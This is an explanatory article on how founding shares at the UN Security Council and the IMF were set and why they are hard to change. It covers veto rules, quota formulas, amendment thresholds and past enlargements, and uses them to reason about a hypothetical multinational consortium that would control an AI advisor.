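# Why founding members' shares are hard to change: Security Council seats, IMF quotas and the design of an AI advisor consortium

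## What was fixed when the Security Council and the IMF were founded?

Governments designed the International Monetary Fund (IMF) at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, in July 1944, and settled the final shape of the United Nations Security Council at San Francisco between April and June 1945. Each time, they had to decide how much say every member would get. A member's *founding share* is the seat, vote or quota it receives when an institution begins, and *rebalancing* means changing members' relative weight afterwards. Eighty years later, the Council has the same five permanent seats, while the IMF's shares have changed slowly and only after long fights.

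Governments may one day face the same choice over advanced AI. A *superhuman advisor* is a hypothetical AI that answers questions better than any human expert but does not itself act. It might tell a finance ministry how a currency crisis will unfold and leave the ministry to decide what to do. An *advisor consortium* is a group of states that jointly owns and controls such a system. No such consortium exists, though there are proposals for similar projects. *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, sketches a US-led international project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Forethought calls the series work in progress and does not currently plan to take most of it further. Evidence about what happens to founding shares over time therefore has to come from older bodies.

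### The Security Council's five names

The Council deals with threats to international peace. It can impose sanctions, send peacekeepers and authorise the use of force, and it can place binding obligations on all 193 UN members, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does the UN Security Council Do?* explains. Fifteen states sit on it. China, France, Russia, the UK and the US are permanent members. The General Assembly, where every UN member has a vote, elects the other ten for two-year terms. (In 1945 there were only six elected seats.)

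Article 23 of the UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, lists the permanent members by name. It sets out considerations for choosing the elected members, namely their contribution to peace and security and a fair geographical spread, but none for the permanent five, so there is no test that one of them could later fail. The text still lists "the Republic of China" and "the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics", although the People's Republic took over the Chinese seat in 1971 and Russia the Soviet one after the USSR broke up.

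Article 27 creates the veto without using the word. The 1945 text, reproduced in the United Nations' *Article 27*, required seven votes out of eleven for any decision; the figure is now nine out of fifteen. Any seven votes could decide a procedural matter, but on everything else the seven had to include "the concurring votes of the permanent members", so one permanent member voting no could defeat a proposal that the other ten supported. The one exception is that a state that is party to a dispute must abstain while the Council is trying to settle it peacefully, though it can vote once the Council turns to sanctions or force. By the Council on Foreign Relations' count, Russia and the Soviet Union before it had blocked 162 resolutions by August 2026, and the US had used its veto 95 times. France and the UK have not used theirs since 1989.

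Four of the Security Council's five permanent members were the "four policemen" that President Roosevelt imagined overseeing the postwar world: the US, the UK, the Soviet Union and China. Roosevelt insisted on China, and Churchill pressed for France as a buffer in Europe. The French wavered, and before the conference they signalled that they would not take a permanent seat. Other line-ups were also considered. According to James (2024), in *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes*, Roosevelt for a while urged a seat for Brazil, and Stalin would have preferred only two members, the Soviet Union and the US. James concludes that there could have been four or six permanent members, but that nobody could have founded a UN with fewer than three vetoes. Van der Merwe and Hadshar reach a similar conclusion in *Research note on the UN Charter*, a rough note written with future AI agreements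 in mind. They judge that some great-power veto was close to inevitable and that France's seat, which has lasted just as long as the veto, was highly contingent.

The political leaders of all four powers wanted a veto, and James thinks the common view that Stalin was to blame for it is mostly wrong. The leaders quarrelled over the narrower question of whether a permanent member should have to abstain when it was a party to the dispute. The Soviets refused to accept any duty to abstain, and at Yalta in February 1945 the three main Allies settled on the partial duty now in Article 27. The US government had its own reasons to want a veto. The US Senate had kept the country out of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, and President Truman later wrote that the Senate would not have passed any arrangement without a veto.

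### Why the smaller states accepted it

Critics of the veto fought to limit it. Herbert Evatt, who led for Australia, was willing to let the great powers veto military action, since they would have to carry it out, but he objected to "a veto on a talking match". Australia proposed that any seven members be able to decide questions of peaceful settlement. On 22 May the critics also sent the sponsoring governments (the US, the UK, the Soviet Union and China) 23 written questions about how far the veto reached.

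The sponsors replied on 7 June with a defence that has some force. Every member of the League's Council had held a veto, so the new rule removed vetoes from most states and gave the great powers nothing they had lacked before. The five permanent members also needed the votes of at least two elected members to reach the required seven, so five elected members voting together could block them. The sponsors ended by saying that there could be no organisation without the voting rule.

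Senator Tom Connally of the US delegation put this more bluntly. He told the delegates they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but they would also have to report that they had torn up the Charter, and he ripped up his copy in front of them. James recounts that on another occasion Connally said the US could simply make an alliance with Britain and Russia "and be done with it". Bargaining theorists call such an alternative to accepting the terms on offer an *outside option*. The great powers had a tolerable one, while everyone else's was something like another League without the major military powers.

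The final committee vote on the veto, on 20 June, was 30 to 2 with 15 abstentions. According to the United Nations yearbook, the conference decided questions of substance by two-thirds of the delegations present and voting. If the same rule held in committee and all 15 abstainers had voted no, the clause would have failed with 30 votes out of 47, or 64 percent, just short of two-thirds. The smaller states probably had the numbers to stop the veto and chose not to use them, which is hard to explain unless they believed Connally.

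The critics of the veto won one real concession. In early June the Soviet foreign minister, Molotov, insisted that the veto must cover even the discussion of a dispute. Truman's envoy Harry Hopkins raised this with Stalin in Moscow on 6 June, and Stalin dropped the demand, calling it insignificant. The critics lost France as a possible leader when it decided it wanted its own veto.

The United Nations account says that several delegations would accept the voting rule more readily if a later conference could revise it, and that they hoped the permanent members would have no veto over the revision. Time magazine reported in 1945 that the small nations had placed great hopes in later amendments, but that the best they could get was a provision for some future constitutional convention. Truman told the closing session that the Charter had not been "poured into a fixed mold", but the permanent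 members kept the power to refuse any amendment. The United Nations' *The San Francisco Conference* notes that the Charter could enter into force only once all five permanent members had ratified it, along with a majority of the other signatories.

### What an IMF quota does

The IMF lends to governments that run short of the foreign currency they need to pay for imports and debts, and it monitors members' economic policies. Each of its 191 members has a *quota*, a sum expressed in Special Drawing Rights (SDRs), the Fund's unit of account. The IMF uses this figure for several purposes.

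An IMF quota is, first, a capital subscription. According to Beijing Review (2010), a joining member pays its quota in full, with up to a quarter in SDRs or widely accepted currencies such as the dollar and the rest in its own currency. The quota also limits how much a member can normally borrow and affects the cost of borrowing, because the IMF levies surcharges on credit above a threshold defined relative to the quota. In an emergency, the IMF can lend far more than the normal limits allow. In February 2022 Argentina owed the Fund about $40 billion, which the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* puts at 902 percent of its quota.

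The IMF's founding rule gave each member 250 *basic votes* plus one vote for each $100,000 of quota (later SDR 100,000). A country with a $1 million quota would have had 260 votes, while the US, with a quota of $2,750 million, had 27,750. If all 44 countries at Bretton Woods had joined, basic votes would have made up about 11 percent of the total, modestly favouring small members. The 250 stayed fixed while quotas grew, so the share of basic votes fell to around 2 percent. An amendment in force since 2011 set it at 5.502 percent of all votes, divided equally among members.

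Delegates at Bretton Woods argued that a single quota should not set a country's contribution, borrowing and votes, since a country might want a large vote but a small contribution. South Africa and Venezuela, which held plenty of gold and dollars, preferred low quotas. The Soviet delegation wanted a $1,200 million quota in the Fund but would subscribe no more than $900 million to its sister institution, the World Bank, where a large subscription brought mostly liabilities. Moscow gave way only at the closing session. Raymond Mikesell, the US Treasury economist who calculated the original quotas, later thought that the founders could easily have used a separate quota for each purpose.

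### A formula worked out backwards

Mikesell worked for Harry Dexter White, the main American architect of the IMF, who had risen from a junior Treasury post in 1934 to chief economist by 1941 (Boughton, 2024, *The Messy Legacy of Harry Dexter White*). By Mikesell's own account, White asked him in April 1943 for a formula based on gold and dollar holdings, national income and foreign trade. White didn't say how to weight these, but he specified the quotas it should produce: about $2.9 billion for the US, about half that for the UK and its colonies, a little less for the Soviet Union, and somewhat less again for China. Roosevelt had already agreed to this ranking of the main wartime allies, and White said he did not care where France ranked.

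Mikesell spent four days on a desk calculator, trying dozens of combinations. The version he settled on was:

quota = (0.02*Y* + 0.05*R* + 0.10*M* + 0.10*V*) × (1 + *X*/*Y*)

Here *Y* is national income, *R* is holdings of gold and dollars, *M* is average imports, *V* is the largest variation in exports, and *X* is average exports. Only the US and Britain had official income figures in 1943, so Mikesell estimated many of the rest from wage rates, tax data and guesses about similar countries. He admitted to taking some liberties to hit the targets. He put China's national income at $12 billion. Two percent of that is $240 million, so most of the $350 million quota that the formula gave China came from this one rough estimate.

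Even then the calculation didn't quite work. The Soviet Union's quota came out at $763 million, far below Britain's $1.3 billion. France was a bigger problem, because an honest calculation would have given it $700 million to $800 million, about twice China's figure. The Treasury's first internal memorandum listed eleven countries and left France out. By January 1944 the Treasury had simply raised China's quota to $600 million and set France's at $500 million.

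At Bretton Woods, White asked Mikesell not to reveal the formula. When delegates on the quota committee demanded to know where their numbers came from, Mikesell gave a rambling twenty-minute talk that made the process sound as scientific as he could. The committee's report gave China a quota of $550 million and France $450 million. Pierre Mendès-France, who headed the French delegation, asked Mikesell how this was possible. Henry Morgenthau, the US Treasury secretary, explained that Roosevelt had promised China fourth place, and Mendès-France became furious.

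Mikesell published these recollections half a century later, and he may have remembered the conversations as more pointed than they were. The calculations are better documented, since a Treasury memorandum from June 1943 contains the formula and some of the results.

The founding quotas totaled about $8.8 billion. The United States now holds the largest IMF quota, at 82.99 billion SDRs, according to Intelpoint.

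| | Security Council, 1945 | Security Council, today | IMF quota share, 1944 | IMF quota share, today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Permanent seat, veto | Permanent seat, veto | 31.3% | 17.4% |
| United Kingdom | Permanent seat, veto | Permanent seat, veto | 14.8% | 4.2% |

If anything, the 1944 figures understate the American and British shares of IMF quotas, because the Soviet Union never joined. Without its $1.2 billion quota, the American share comes to about 36 percent and the British share to about 17 percent.

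Britain's row shows the difference between the two designs. The Charter names the permanent members, so removing Britain would require amending Article 23, which Britain could block. The IMF's founding treaty instead gives each member a numerical quota, and the Fund must review all quotas at least every five years. A review can end with no change, and the formula behind the quotas has been disputed ever since the founding. Still, without anyone having to propose ending its status as a great power, Britain has lost more than two-thirds of its founding share in the IMF, largely because other members' quotas grew faster.

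## Who must agree before a founding share can change?

Changing members' shares at the Security Council or the IMF takes two steps. Diplomats or finance ministers vote for the change, and then governments approve it at home, often with their parliaments' permission. Much of the power to block a reform lies in the second step, where a government can stop it by doing nothing.

### Two routes through the UN Charter

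Adding a seat to the Security Council requires amending the Charter, because Article 23 sets the number of seats and names the five permanent members. The usual route is Article 108, under which an amendment first needs the votes of two-thirds of the General Assembly's members, currently 129 of 193. The threshold is based on total membership, so abstaining or being absent has the same effect as voting no. Nobody has a veto at this stage, so an amendment could pass the Assembly even if all five permanent members voted against it.

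Two-thirds of the members must then ratify the amendment, "including all the permanent members of the Security Council". A permanent member can block it by not ratifying, without having to announce or defend a veto, and Article 108 sets no deadline. Once enough states have ratified, the amendment binds every member, so up to 64 states, none of them permanent members, could be bound by a change they had rejected.

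The number of countries that support a reform is therefore a poor guide to whether it will happen. Yokota (2026), in *Can majority support alone bring about Security Council reform?*, makes this point about the G4, the four countries (Brazil, Germany, India and Japan) that back one another's bids for permanent seats. In September 2026 their foreign ministers asserted that a majority of UN members wants more permanent and non-permanent seats. A bare majority is 97 states, but an amendment needs 129. It is also easier to favour expansion in general than to vote for a text that settles who gets which seat.

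Article 109 provides the other route, a conference to review the whole Charter. The smaller delegations at San Francisco got this provision when they asked for an easier way to revise the voting rule. Two-thirds of the Assembly and any nine Council members can call a conference. Since the ten elected members could supply all nine votes, the permanent five cannot prevent it by themselves. Each state has one vote at the conference, and two-thirds can recommend a change. But the change takes effect only when two-thirds of UN members, again including all five permanent Council members, have ratified it.

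The founders tried to make a first review conference likely. If none had met before the Assembly's tenth annual session, the question would go on that session's agenda automatically, and a simple majority of the Assembly plus any seven Council members could then call one. The tenth session came in 1955, but no review conference has ever met. The only change members have made to these rules was to raise the Council votes needed to call a conference from seven to nine, after they enlarged the Council in the 1960s. The treaty record of the United Nations (1965) shows that even this minor change, which the Assembly adopted in December 1965, did not enter into force until June 1968.

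### Why 16.5 percent of the votes is enough at the IMF

The IMF's founding treaty, the Articles of Agreement, has one rule for changing quotas and another for changing the treaty itself. Both appear in the text that the Government of Canada's *Bretton Woods and Related Agreements Act* (1985) reprints as a schedule. Under Article III, any change in quotas needs 85 percent of the total voting power. As with the Assembly's two-thirds, abstaining amounts to voting no. The Congressional Research Service puts the US voting share at 16.49 percent, so the most that all the other members can muster is:

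100 − 16.49 = 83.51 percent

That leaves them 1.49 points short. Any member with more than 15 percent of the votes has a *blocking share*, meaning it can stop the decision alone. Only the United States has one, though any group of members that together hold more than 15 percent can also stop the decision.

Under Article III, a member's quota also cannot change until that member has consented and paid. This rule protects the member's quota but not its share of the total. Britain could have refused every change to its own quota, and its share would still have shrunk as other quotas grew. Only the United States can keep its share from falling, because no other member can block everyone else's increases on its own. On the Security Council, all five permanent members have this kind of protection, because any one of them can stop the group from growing.

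Some reforms beyond quotas, such as changing the number of basic votes, require amending the treaty under Article XXVIII. The Board of Governors, where every member has a representative, must first approve the text. Then three-fifths of the members (115 of today's 191), holding 85 percent of the votes, must accept it. Every member must accept a change to any of three provisions: the right to leave the Fund, the rule that no member's quota changes without its consent, and an old safeguard on exchange rates. Even the smallest member could therefore block any attempt to abolish the consent rule.

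From these rules one can work out who is able to block each kind of change.

| Change | What it needs | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Charter amendment | 129 votes in the Assembly, then 129 ratifications including all five permanent members | Any permanent member, or any 65 UN members |
| Calling a Charter review conference | 129 votes in the Assembly and any nine Council members | Any 65 UN members, or any seven Council members |
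| Change in IMF quotas | 85% of votes, plus consent from each member whose quota changes | The US, or any group with more than 15% of votes; each member for its own quota |
| Amendment of the IMF's treaty | Acceptance by 115 members with 85% of votes | The US, any group with more than 15% of votes, or any 77 members |
| Amendment of the three protected IMF provisions | Acceptance by all 191 members | Any member |

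### How 80 percent became 85

The original threshold for changing IMF quotas was lower. The 1945 text in the U.S. Statutes at Large required a four-fifths majority, so a member needed more than 20 percent of the votes to block a change alone. The United States began with about a third of the votes, well above that level, but by the mid-1970s its share had fallen to 20.75 percent.

In *A Report on Certain Recent Legal Developments in the International Monetary Fund*, Joseph Gold (1976), then the IMF's general counsel, described the bargain that followed. Members agreed to raise total quotas from SDR 29.2 billion to SDR 39 billion and to double the share of the big oil exporters. They also agreed not to reduce the combined share of the other developing countries, so the industrial countries' share had to fall. The US voting share would have dropped to 19.96 percent, leaving the other members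 with 80.04 percent, just enough to amend the treaty over American objections.

The United States accepted the cut on the understanding that amendments, and the other decisions that needed 80 percent, would now need 85 percent. Gold wrote that new members might otherwise have pushed the American share "below the Plimsoll line", the mark on a ship's hull that shows how low it may safely sit. General reviews of quotas already needed 85 percent. In 1976 the United States saved its veto over amendments and various other major decisions.

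The higher threshold also meant that a group of other members could block a decision with just over 15 percent of the votes instead of just over 20. The same package of amendments greatly increased the number of decisions that needed a special majority of either 70 or 85 percent. Gold noted that members therefore cared more about their relative voting power in that quota review than in earlier ones. So the deal that let the American share fall probably made later changes in shares harder to negotiate.

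The United States can now give up much less of its vote share without losing its veto than it could after that deal. GlobalCapital's *IMF must rebalance vote shares to avoid division*, an opinion article, cites reports that reapplying the formula behind the 2010 reform would cut the country's share by about 2.5 points, to roughly 14 percent. The other members could then change their own quotas and amend most of the treaty without American consent, but they would still need it to change the American quota. The United States could still block a decision if it found an ally with a little over one percent of the votes, so the practical loss might be modest. The political loss would be larger, because a US administration would have to explain to Congress why it had given up a veto that the country had held since 1945.

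The American share could also fall below 15 percent if other members' votes grew while the American number stayed the same. The World Economic Forum raised this possibility in discussing a plan to let other members' increases go ahead before Congress had approved the American one. An increase of about 12 percent in everyone else's votes alone would bring the US share down to 15 percent.

IMF members agreed in 2023 to raise quotas by half, but the IMF explains that no member's increase takes effect until members with at least 85 percent of total quotas have consented in writing. The United States holds 17.42 percent, according to Ethiopian Business Review's *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November to Approve 50% Quota*, so the other members, with 82.58 percent, cannot meet that threshold without it. An increase of that size that excluded the United States would leave it with under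 12 percent.

### The lock at home

Many governments can't give written consent on their own authority. In the United States, section 286c of Title 22 of the U.S. Code bars the president and anyone else from consenting to a change in the US quota or accepting an amendment to the IMF's treaty unless Congress passes a law to authorise it. The provision dates from the July 1945 act by which the country joined the Fund, though Congress rewrote its list of restricted actions in 1976.

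Under that section, the American governor at the IMF can vote for a package of quota increases, but the government cannot then consent to its own part of the package without authorisation from Congress. An administration can therefore help to pass a reform in good faith and then fail to secure American consent. This happened with the 2010 reform, which passed with more than 95 percent of the votes but did not come into force until January 2016. The Biden administration and then the Trump administration asked Congress to authorise the 2023 increase, but Congress had not done so by December 2025. In May 2026, the Executive Board gave members another six months to consent, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026).

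Congress can hold up an increase without a majority voting against it. The leaders of either chamber can leave the bill off the schedule, or delay it until they get something unrelated in return. Amending the UN Charter also requires domestic approval, since Article 108 leaves ratification to each state's "respective constitutional processes". In the United States, two-thirds of the senators present must approve an amendment, so 34 senators could keep a new permanent member off the Security Council even if every government wanted it there.

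### When no agreement means no change

The *default outcome* is what happens if the parties fail to agree. In both bodies, everyone then keeps the share they have. The IMF's regular quota reviews can end without a change, and the Charter has no regular review.

Suppose three states hold 50, 30 and 20 percent of the votes in an organisation, and all three must agree to change the shares. The third state has grown rich and wants 35 percent, mostly at the first state's expense. If the old shares continue when talks fail, the first state has no reason to give up anything. Now suppose the shares expire at the end of the year and the organisation closes unless all three agree on new ones. The first state would probably accept 35 or 40 percent rather than nothing. All three states have a veto in both cases, but the outcome changes because a veto in the second case would close the organisation.

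The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf developed a theory of this in the 1980s, using West Germany's federal programmes and the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union. What he called the *joint-decision trap* arises when a central body's decisions depend on its member governments, those governments must agree unanimously or nearly so, and the existing policy continues if they fail to agree. Governments that benefit from the existing policy can then hold the others to it. Unanimity would be fairly harmless if a failed vote left each government free to go its own way. The decision rule is also hard to change, because changing it requires the consent of the governments that gain from it.

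The main objection to Scharpf's "joint-decision trap" is that the European Community escaped it. Scharpf's article came out in German in 1985, and the next year all the member governments signed the Single European Act, which replaced unanimity with weighted majority voting for much of the law needed to create a single market. Scharpf later accepted that the original argument had paid too little attention to the European Commission and the Court of Justice, which could advance policy without unanimous agreement among governments.

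It is a good objection, but it doesn't apply well to the Security Council. No UN official or court can add a seat. European governments also gave up their vetoes in return for a bigger market, which each expected to benefit from. It is hard to think of anything Brazil or India could offer that all five permanent members would value as much as keeping the group small.

The political scientist George Tsebelis, who set out the approach most fully in his 2002 book *Veto Players*, defines a *veto player* as any person or body whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. Policy becomes harder to change as the number of veto players rises and as their preferences move further apart. An extra veto player makes no difference if its views fall within the range of those already there. The United States counts as several veto players on IMF quotas, since the House, the Senate and normally the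 president must all agree. A Charter amendment involves even more, because it needs the agreement of the five permanent Security Council members and any legislatures that must approve their ratification.

Critics such as Steffen Ganghof have pointed out that it is hard to establish what veto players want except by watching what they do, so any deadlock can be explained afterwards by supposing that their preferences were far apart. The Security Council presents this problem because a permanent member that sincerely wants new members looks the same as one that praises reform but never intends to ratify it, until an amendment comes up for ratification.

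Tsebelis's approach also works best when players judge a proposal only on the policy itself. If members looked only at shares and every loser had a veto, no change could pass, because shares add up to 100 percent and one member's gain is another's loss. The United States accepted a smaller share in 1976 because it got something other than votes in return. The Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026) observes that voting reform at these institutions usually accompanies a decision to raise more money. When existing members want a bigger Fund, they lose something by waiting, and countries that are willing to pay can ask for votes in exchange. A permanent seat on the Security Council carries no subscription, so countries seeking one have no comparable moment when the other members need them.

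### Why anyone would write rules this rigid

The case for entrenching founding shares is that powerful states may not join unless their shares are protected, or may leave if they lose that protection. The American delegation at San Francisco made the same argument about the veto.

The IMF has a further reason to require a member's consent, because a quota is partly an obligation to pay. Without the consent rule, a large enough majority could vote to raise a rich member's subscription, and few finance ministries would agree to that. Any member can also leave the Fund by written notice, which takes effect the day it arrives, so if the others outvoted a large contributor on its share, they might lose its contribution.

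The IMF's history even suggests that a protected veto can make shares easier to change. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States chose to accept a smaller voting share, making room for new members and reducing its financial commitment while keeping its veto over major decisions. If every lost point had threatened the veto, American governments would probably have fought each reduction. But this works only while the share has room to fall before it reaches the minimum needed to block decisions. The American share is 1.49 points above that minimum, so the next sizeable cut would end the veto.

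For the Charter, the argument supports some protection more clearly than permanent protection. The great powers insisted on a veto over the Council's decisions, and they kept a veto over amendments when smaller states asked them to give it up. It is much less clear that they would have refused to join a UN in which the veto over amendments lapsed after, say, thirty years. A guarantee of that length would have lasted for the rest of most negotiators' careers.

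## Why has the Security Council been enlarged only once?

The Security Council is hard to enlarge because any permanent member can block the change by refusing to ratify it. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because all five ratified an enlargement in 1965. An easier rule doesn't guarantee that enlargement will go smoothly, either. The League of Nations had an easier rule, but one of its larger members still left after a quarrel over a single new seat.

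### One seat for Germany

The League's Council also had permanent and elected members, four permanent (Britain, France, Italy and Japan) and six elected at the start of 1926. Under Article 4 of the Covenant, the League's founding treaty, the Council could create a permanent seat if a majority of the Assembly approved, and governments did not have to ratify the change. But every Council member had a veto, so any of the ten could block a new seat.

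Germany had agreed to join the League as part of the Locarno treaties of 1925, which guaranteed its borders with France and Belgium and would take effect only once it was a member. It expected a permanent seat, and few governments objected, but other countries wanted one too. In a 1926 letter in the collection Documents on Irish Foreign Policy, an Irish diplomat noted that Poland was a candidate and predicted that Spain and Brazil, which held elected seats, would not accept any permanent seats beyond Germany's unless they got them as well. Britain had promised Spain its support four years earlier. Germany refused to enter if anyone else received a permanent seat at the same time, and according to the Auckland Star's *The League Council* (1926), Sweden planned to block every candidate except Germany.

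No arrangement could satisfy all of these governments. TIME reported that Spain and Brazil had told their delegates to veto Germany's permanent seat unless their own countries got one too. The Council met on 8 March, and Weimarer Republik e.V.'s *March 1926* dates the collapse of the talks to 17 March, when the members postponed the question until the autumn. Brazil had refused to give way. People at the time assumed that another power was manipulating it, but a later history, *Brazil and the league council crisis of 1926*, finds that Brazil had followed its own agenda in Geneva for years.

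The League got round the problem by making elected seats more attractive. The Auckland Star's *League of Nations* (1926) reported in June that Lord Cecil, speaking for Britain, had proposed three-year terms, with a third of the seats up for election each year. The League adopted three-year terms, raised the number of elected seats from six to nine and let some members stand for re-election, which gave Poland something close to a permanent seat. Germany took its place in September. By then Brazil had announced that it was leaving the League, and it never returned. Spain also gave notice, but reversed its decision in 1928 before its departure took effect.

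The easier rule worked in 1926, after six months and some damage, and again in 1934, when the Soviet Union joined with a permanent seat. In 1926, elected members that hoped for promotion obstructed Germany's entry, while the permanent members, whose rank Germany would share, were willing to let it in. Spain and Brazil had put up with ranking below Britain and France for years, but they were much less willing to see another country placed above them.

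### How the Council gained four elected seats

The UN had 51 members in 1945, 13 of them in Africa and Asia. By 1965 decolonisation had brought the total to 114, with 61 in Africa and Asia, according to President Johnson's message in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *United Nations Charter Amendments* (1965). The Security Council still had six elected seats, which members shared out by region under a "gentlemen's agreement" from the UN's first years. Latin America held two of these seats with about a fifth of the UN's members, while African and Asian states averaged two and a half seats with more than half of the members. The half seat came from splitting two-year terms, as when Czechoslovakia sat in 1964 and Malaysia took over the seat in 1965.

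In late 1963 the African and Asian states spent more than six weeks negotiating a remedy with the other regional groups. Resolution 1991 A raised the number of elected seats from six to ten, and the votes needed for a decision from seven to nine. It reserved five elected seats for Africa and Asia, two for Latin America, two for Western Europe and "other" states such as Canada and Australia, and one for Eastern Europe. It also asked governments to ratify the Charter amendments by 1 September 1965.

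The General Assembly adopted the enlargement on 17 December 1963 by 97 votes to 11, with 4 abstentions; it needed 76 votes in favour. The roll call in the UN General Assembly's *1285th Plenary Meeting* (1963) shows that China, whose seat was then held by the Nationalist government in Taipei, was the only permanent member to vote in favour. Yet the United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27 and 61 of the Charter* shows that all five permanent members had ratified by 31 August 1965, a day before the deadline.

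| Permanent member | Vote in December 1963 | Ratification in 1965 |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Against | 10 February |
| United Kingdom | Abstained | 4 June |
| China (Taipei) | For | 2 August |
| France | Against | 24 August |
| United States | Abstained | 31 August |

None of the four that withheld their support had rejected enlargement in principle. The Soviet delegate, Fedorenko, argued that no amendment could be lawful while the People's Republic of China was shut out of the UN, and said Beijing had told Moscow that China preferred to redistribute the existing seats. Albania, which was close to Beijing, accused him of distorting the Chinese position. Indonesia then read out a Chinese message from that September, in which Beijing described the number of seats and China's representation as two entirely different matters. France wanted to wait for a text that everyone could accept.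 The US secretary of state, Dean Rusk, later told the Senate committee that the United States had abstained partly because there had been no time to consult the Senate.

France and the Soviet Union had asked to postpone the vote. Ethiopia's delegate objected that African states had negotiated for six weeks and shouldn't now be told to wait, and that any further bargaining could take place after the vote. Voting first turned out to be good tactics, because once 97 states had voted for a specific text, each permanent member had to decide whether to be the one that stopped it.

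### Why all five ratified

Leaving the permanent seats and the veto unchanged surely helped the amendment pass, though the permanent members did give something up. Under the old rules, the six elected members needed at least one permanent member's vote to reach the required seven. After the amendment, the ten elected members could reach the required nine by themselves and carry a procedural decision against all five permanent members. The unchanged veto also doesn't explain the timing, since African and Asian states had been asking for more elected seats for years, and those seats would not have affected the veto either.

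The size and unity of the majority explain more. India's delegate said the negotiations had succeeded because the African and Asian delegations "were solid on this question", and thanked Argentina, Brazil and Mexico for their help. The Latin Americans had a practical reason to help, because the regional shares were only an informal agreement and the Assembly elects the non-permanent members by a two-thirds vote with no veto. Harlan Cleveland, an assistant secretary of state, warned the senators that without more room on the Council, the Assembly's majority had the votes to "raid" Latin American and West European seats. But the 61 African and Asian states were short of two-thirds, so they would have needed allies to fill those seats themselves, though they had more than enough votes to stop anyone else from filling them.

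The default outcome was therefore different from the one reformers face today. If the amendment failed, the Council would stay at eleven seats, but its older elected members could not count on keeping theirs. Rusk told the committee that African and Asian states would "simply not accept" the distribution of seats from twenty years earlier. He also reassured the senators about voting in a Council of fifteen. The United States, Britain, France and Taipei had four votes between them. Two West Europeans and two Latin Americans would make eight, so the United States would need only one African or Asian vote to reach the nine needed for a decision. Blocking a decision would take seven votes, which it could find without African or Asian support. Rusk's arithmetic was correct, though he had good reason to make the amendment sound harmless to sceptical senators.

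The Soviet Union probably reversed its position because it was competing with China for influence in the new African and Asian states. The Soviet government gave Washington no explanation, and Rusk could only guess that the reversal had to do with the African and Asian group. The timing is consistent with this, since Poland, Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and Romania, which had all voted no with Moscow, ratified in the five weeks before it did. Beijing had also announced that it would not object to the amendments even while it remained outside the UN, so the Soviet Union was opposing African and Asian demands on behalf of a government that did not object to them. France's reasons are harder to establish, but by August it would probably have been alone in blocking the amendments if it had refused to ratify.

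The Economic and Social Council, which coordinates the UN's economic work, has been enlarged twice through the same amendment procedure that a new Security Council seat requires. The Assembly voted to enlarge it from 18 to 27 members in 1963, on the same day it voted to enlarge the Security Council, and later to 54. The United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27, 61, 109* shows that the Assembly adopted the second enlargement in December 1971 and that it came into force in September 1973. So governments can complete the procedure when they have little to fear from the result, as they did with a council that has no veto or permanent seats and can't impose sanctions or authorise a war.

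The 1965 enlargement also removed much of the pressure that had produced it. African and Asian states now make up a little over half of the UN's members and hold half of the elected seats, so they have less reason to threaten other states' seats. Rusk expected perhaps ten or twelve more countries to join and saw no need to revisit the seats soon, but 79 have joined since. The UN had about ten members for every Council seat before the enlargement and has nearly thirteen now.

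### Two permanent seats change hands

Two of the five permanent seats have changed holders since 1965, and neither change required an amendment. In October 1971 the General Assembly voted 76 to 35, with 17 abstentions, to recognise the People's Republic as the only lawful representative of China and to expel the delegates from Taipei. The Assembly treated this as a question of who represented an existing member. Admitting a new member would have required the Security Council's recommendation, which Taipei or Washington could have vetoed, whereas neither could block the change in the Assembly.

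The Soviet seat passed to Russia with even less formality. On 21 December 1991 the leaders of eleven former Soviet republics backed Russia's claim to continue the Soviet Union's membership, and three days later President Yeltsin informed the UN secretary-general by letter that Russia was doing so. No member objected, and there was no vote. The UN's treaty record now lists the Soviet ratification of February 1965 under "Russian Federation".

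The jurist Yehuda Blum argued in 1992 that it was legally wrong for Russia to take over the Soviet seat, because the Soviet Union's membership had ended along with the state and Russia should have applied to join like the other republics. UN members took that approach with Yugoslavia that same year, when they told Serbia and Montenegro, which claimed to be the same state as the old federation, to apply for membership. Political convenience probably accounts for much of the difference. If the Soviet seat had lapsed, filling it would have required amending Article 23, giving other countries an opening to ask for seats of their own. Accepting Russia's letter avoided this and kept the number of permanent members at five.

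### The Razali plan

India and nine other developing countries put the Council's membership back on the Assembly's agenda in 1979, under the title "Question of equitable representation on and increase in the membership of the Security Council". The Assembly then postponed the matter for more than a decade. The *Handbook on Security Council Reform* (2018), compiled by the L.69 Group of developing countries, which campaigns for enlargement, contrasts this delay with the 1963 amendment, which members negotiated and adopted within a single session. In December 1992, 35 members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of states outside the Cold War alliances, got the Assembly to ask the secretary-general for a report. A year later the Assembly set up a working group open to every UN member.

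By 1997 the group had been meeting for three years without agreeing on anything. Its chairman, Razali Ismail of Malaysia, who was also the Assembly's president, then wrote his own plan. It would have added five permanent and four elected seats, according to the United Nations' *Assembly President Proposes Increase in Security Council Membership to 24* (1997). Africa, Asia, and Latin America and the Caribbean would each get one permanent seat for a developing country, and the other two would go to industrialised states, which everyone took to mean Germany and Japan. None of the new permanent members would have a veto. Razali admitted that this discriminated between old and new permanent members, and answered "So be it". He said the new ones would be elected and would not have inherited their powers from 1945.

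The plan put off the hardest decisions. The Assembly would first vote on the framework, without naming any countries. By the end of February 1998 it would choose the five new permanent members, each by a two-thirds majority. A week later it would vote on the Charter amendment, and ratification would follow. No new permanent member could take a seat until all five had been chosen, so Germany and Japan could not get in before the developing countries. The full text, in Global Policy Forum's *Razali Reform Paper* (1997), also required 15 of 24 votes for a Council decision. All permanent members, old and new, would pay the same percentage surcharge for peacekeeping, and a conference would review the arrangement ten years after it came into force.

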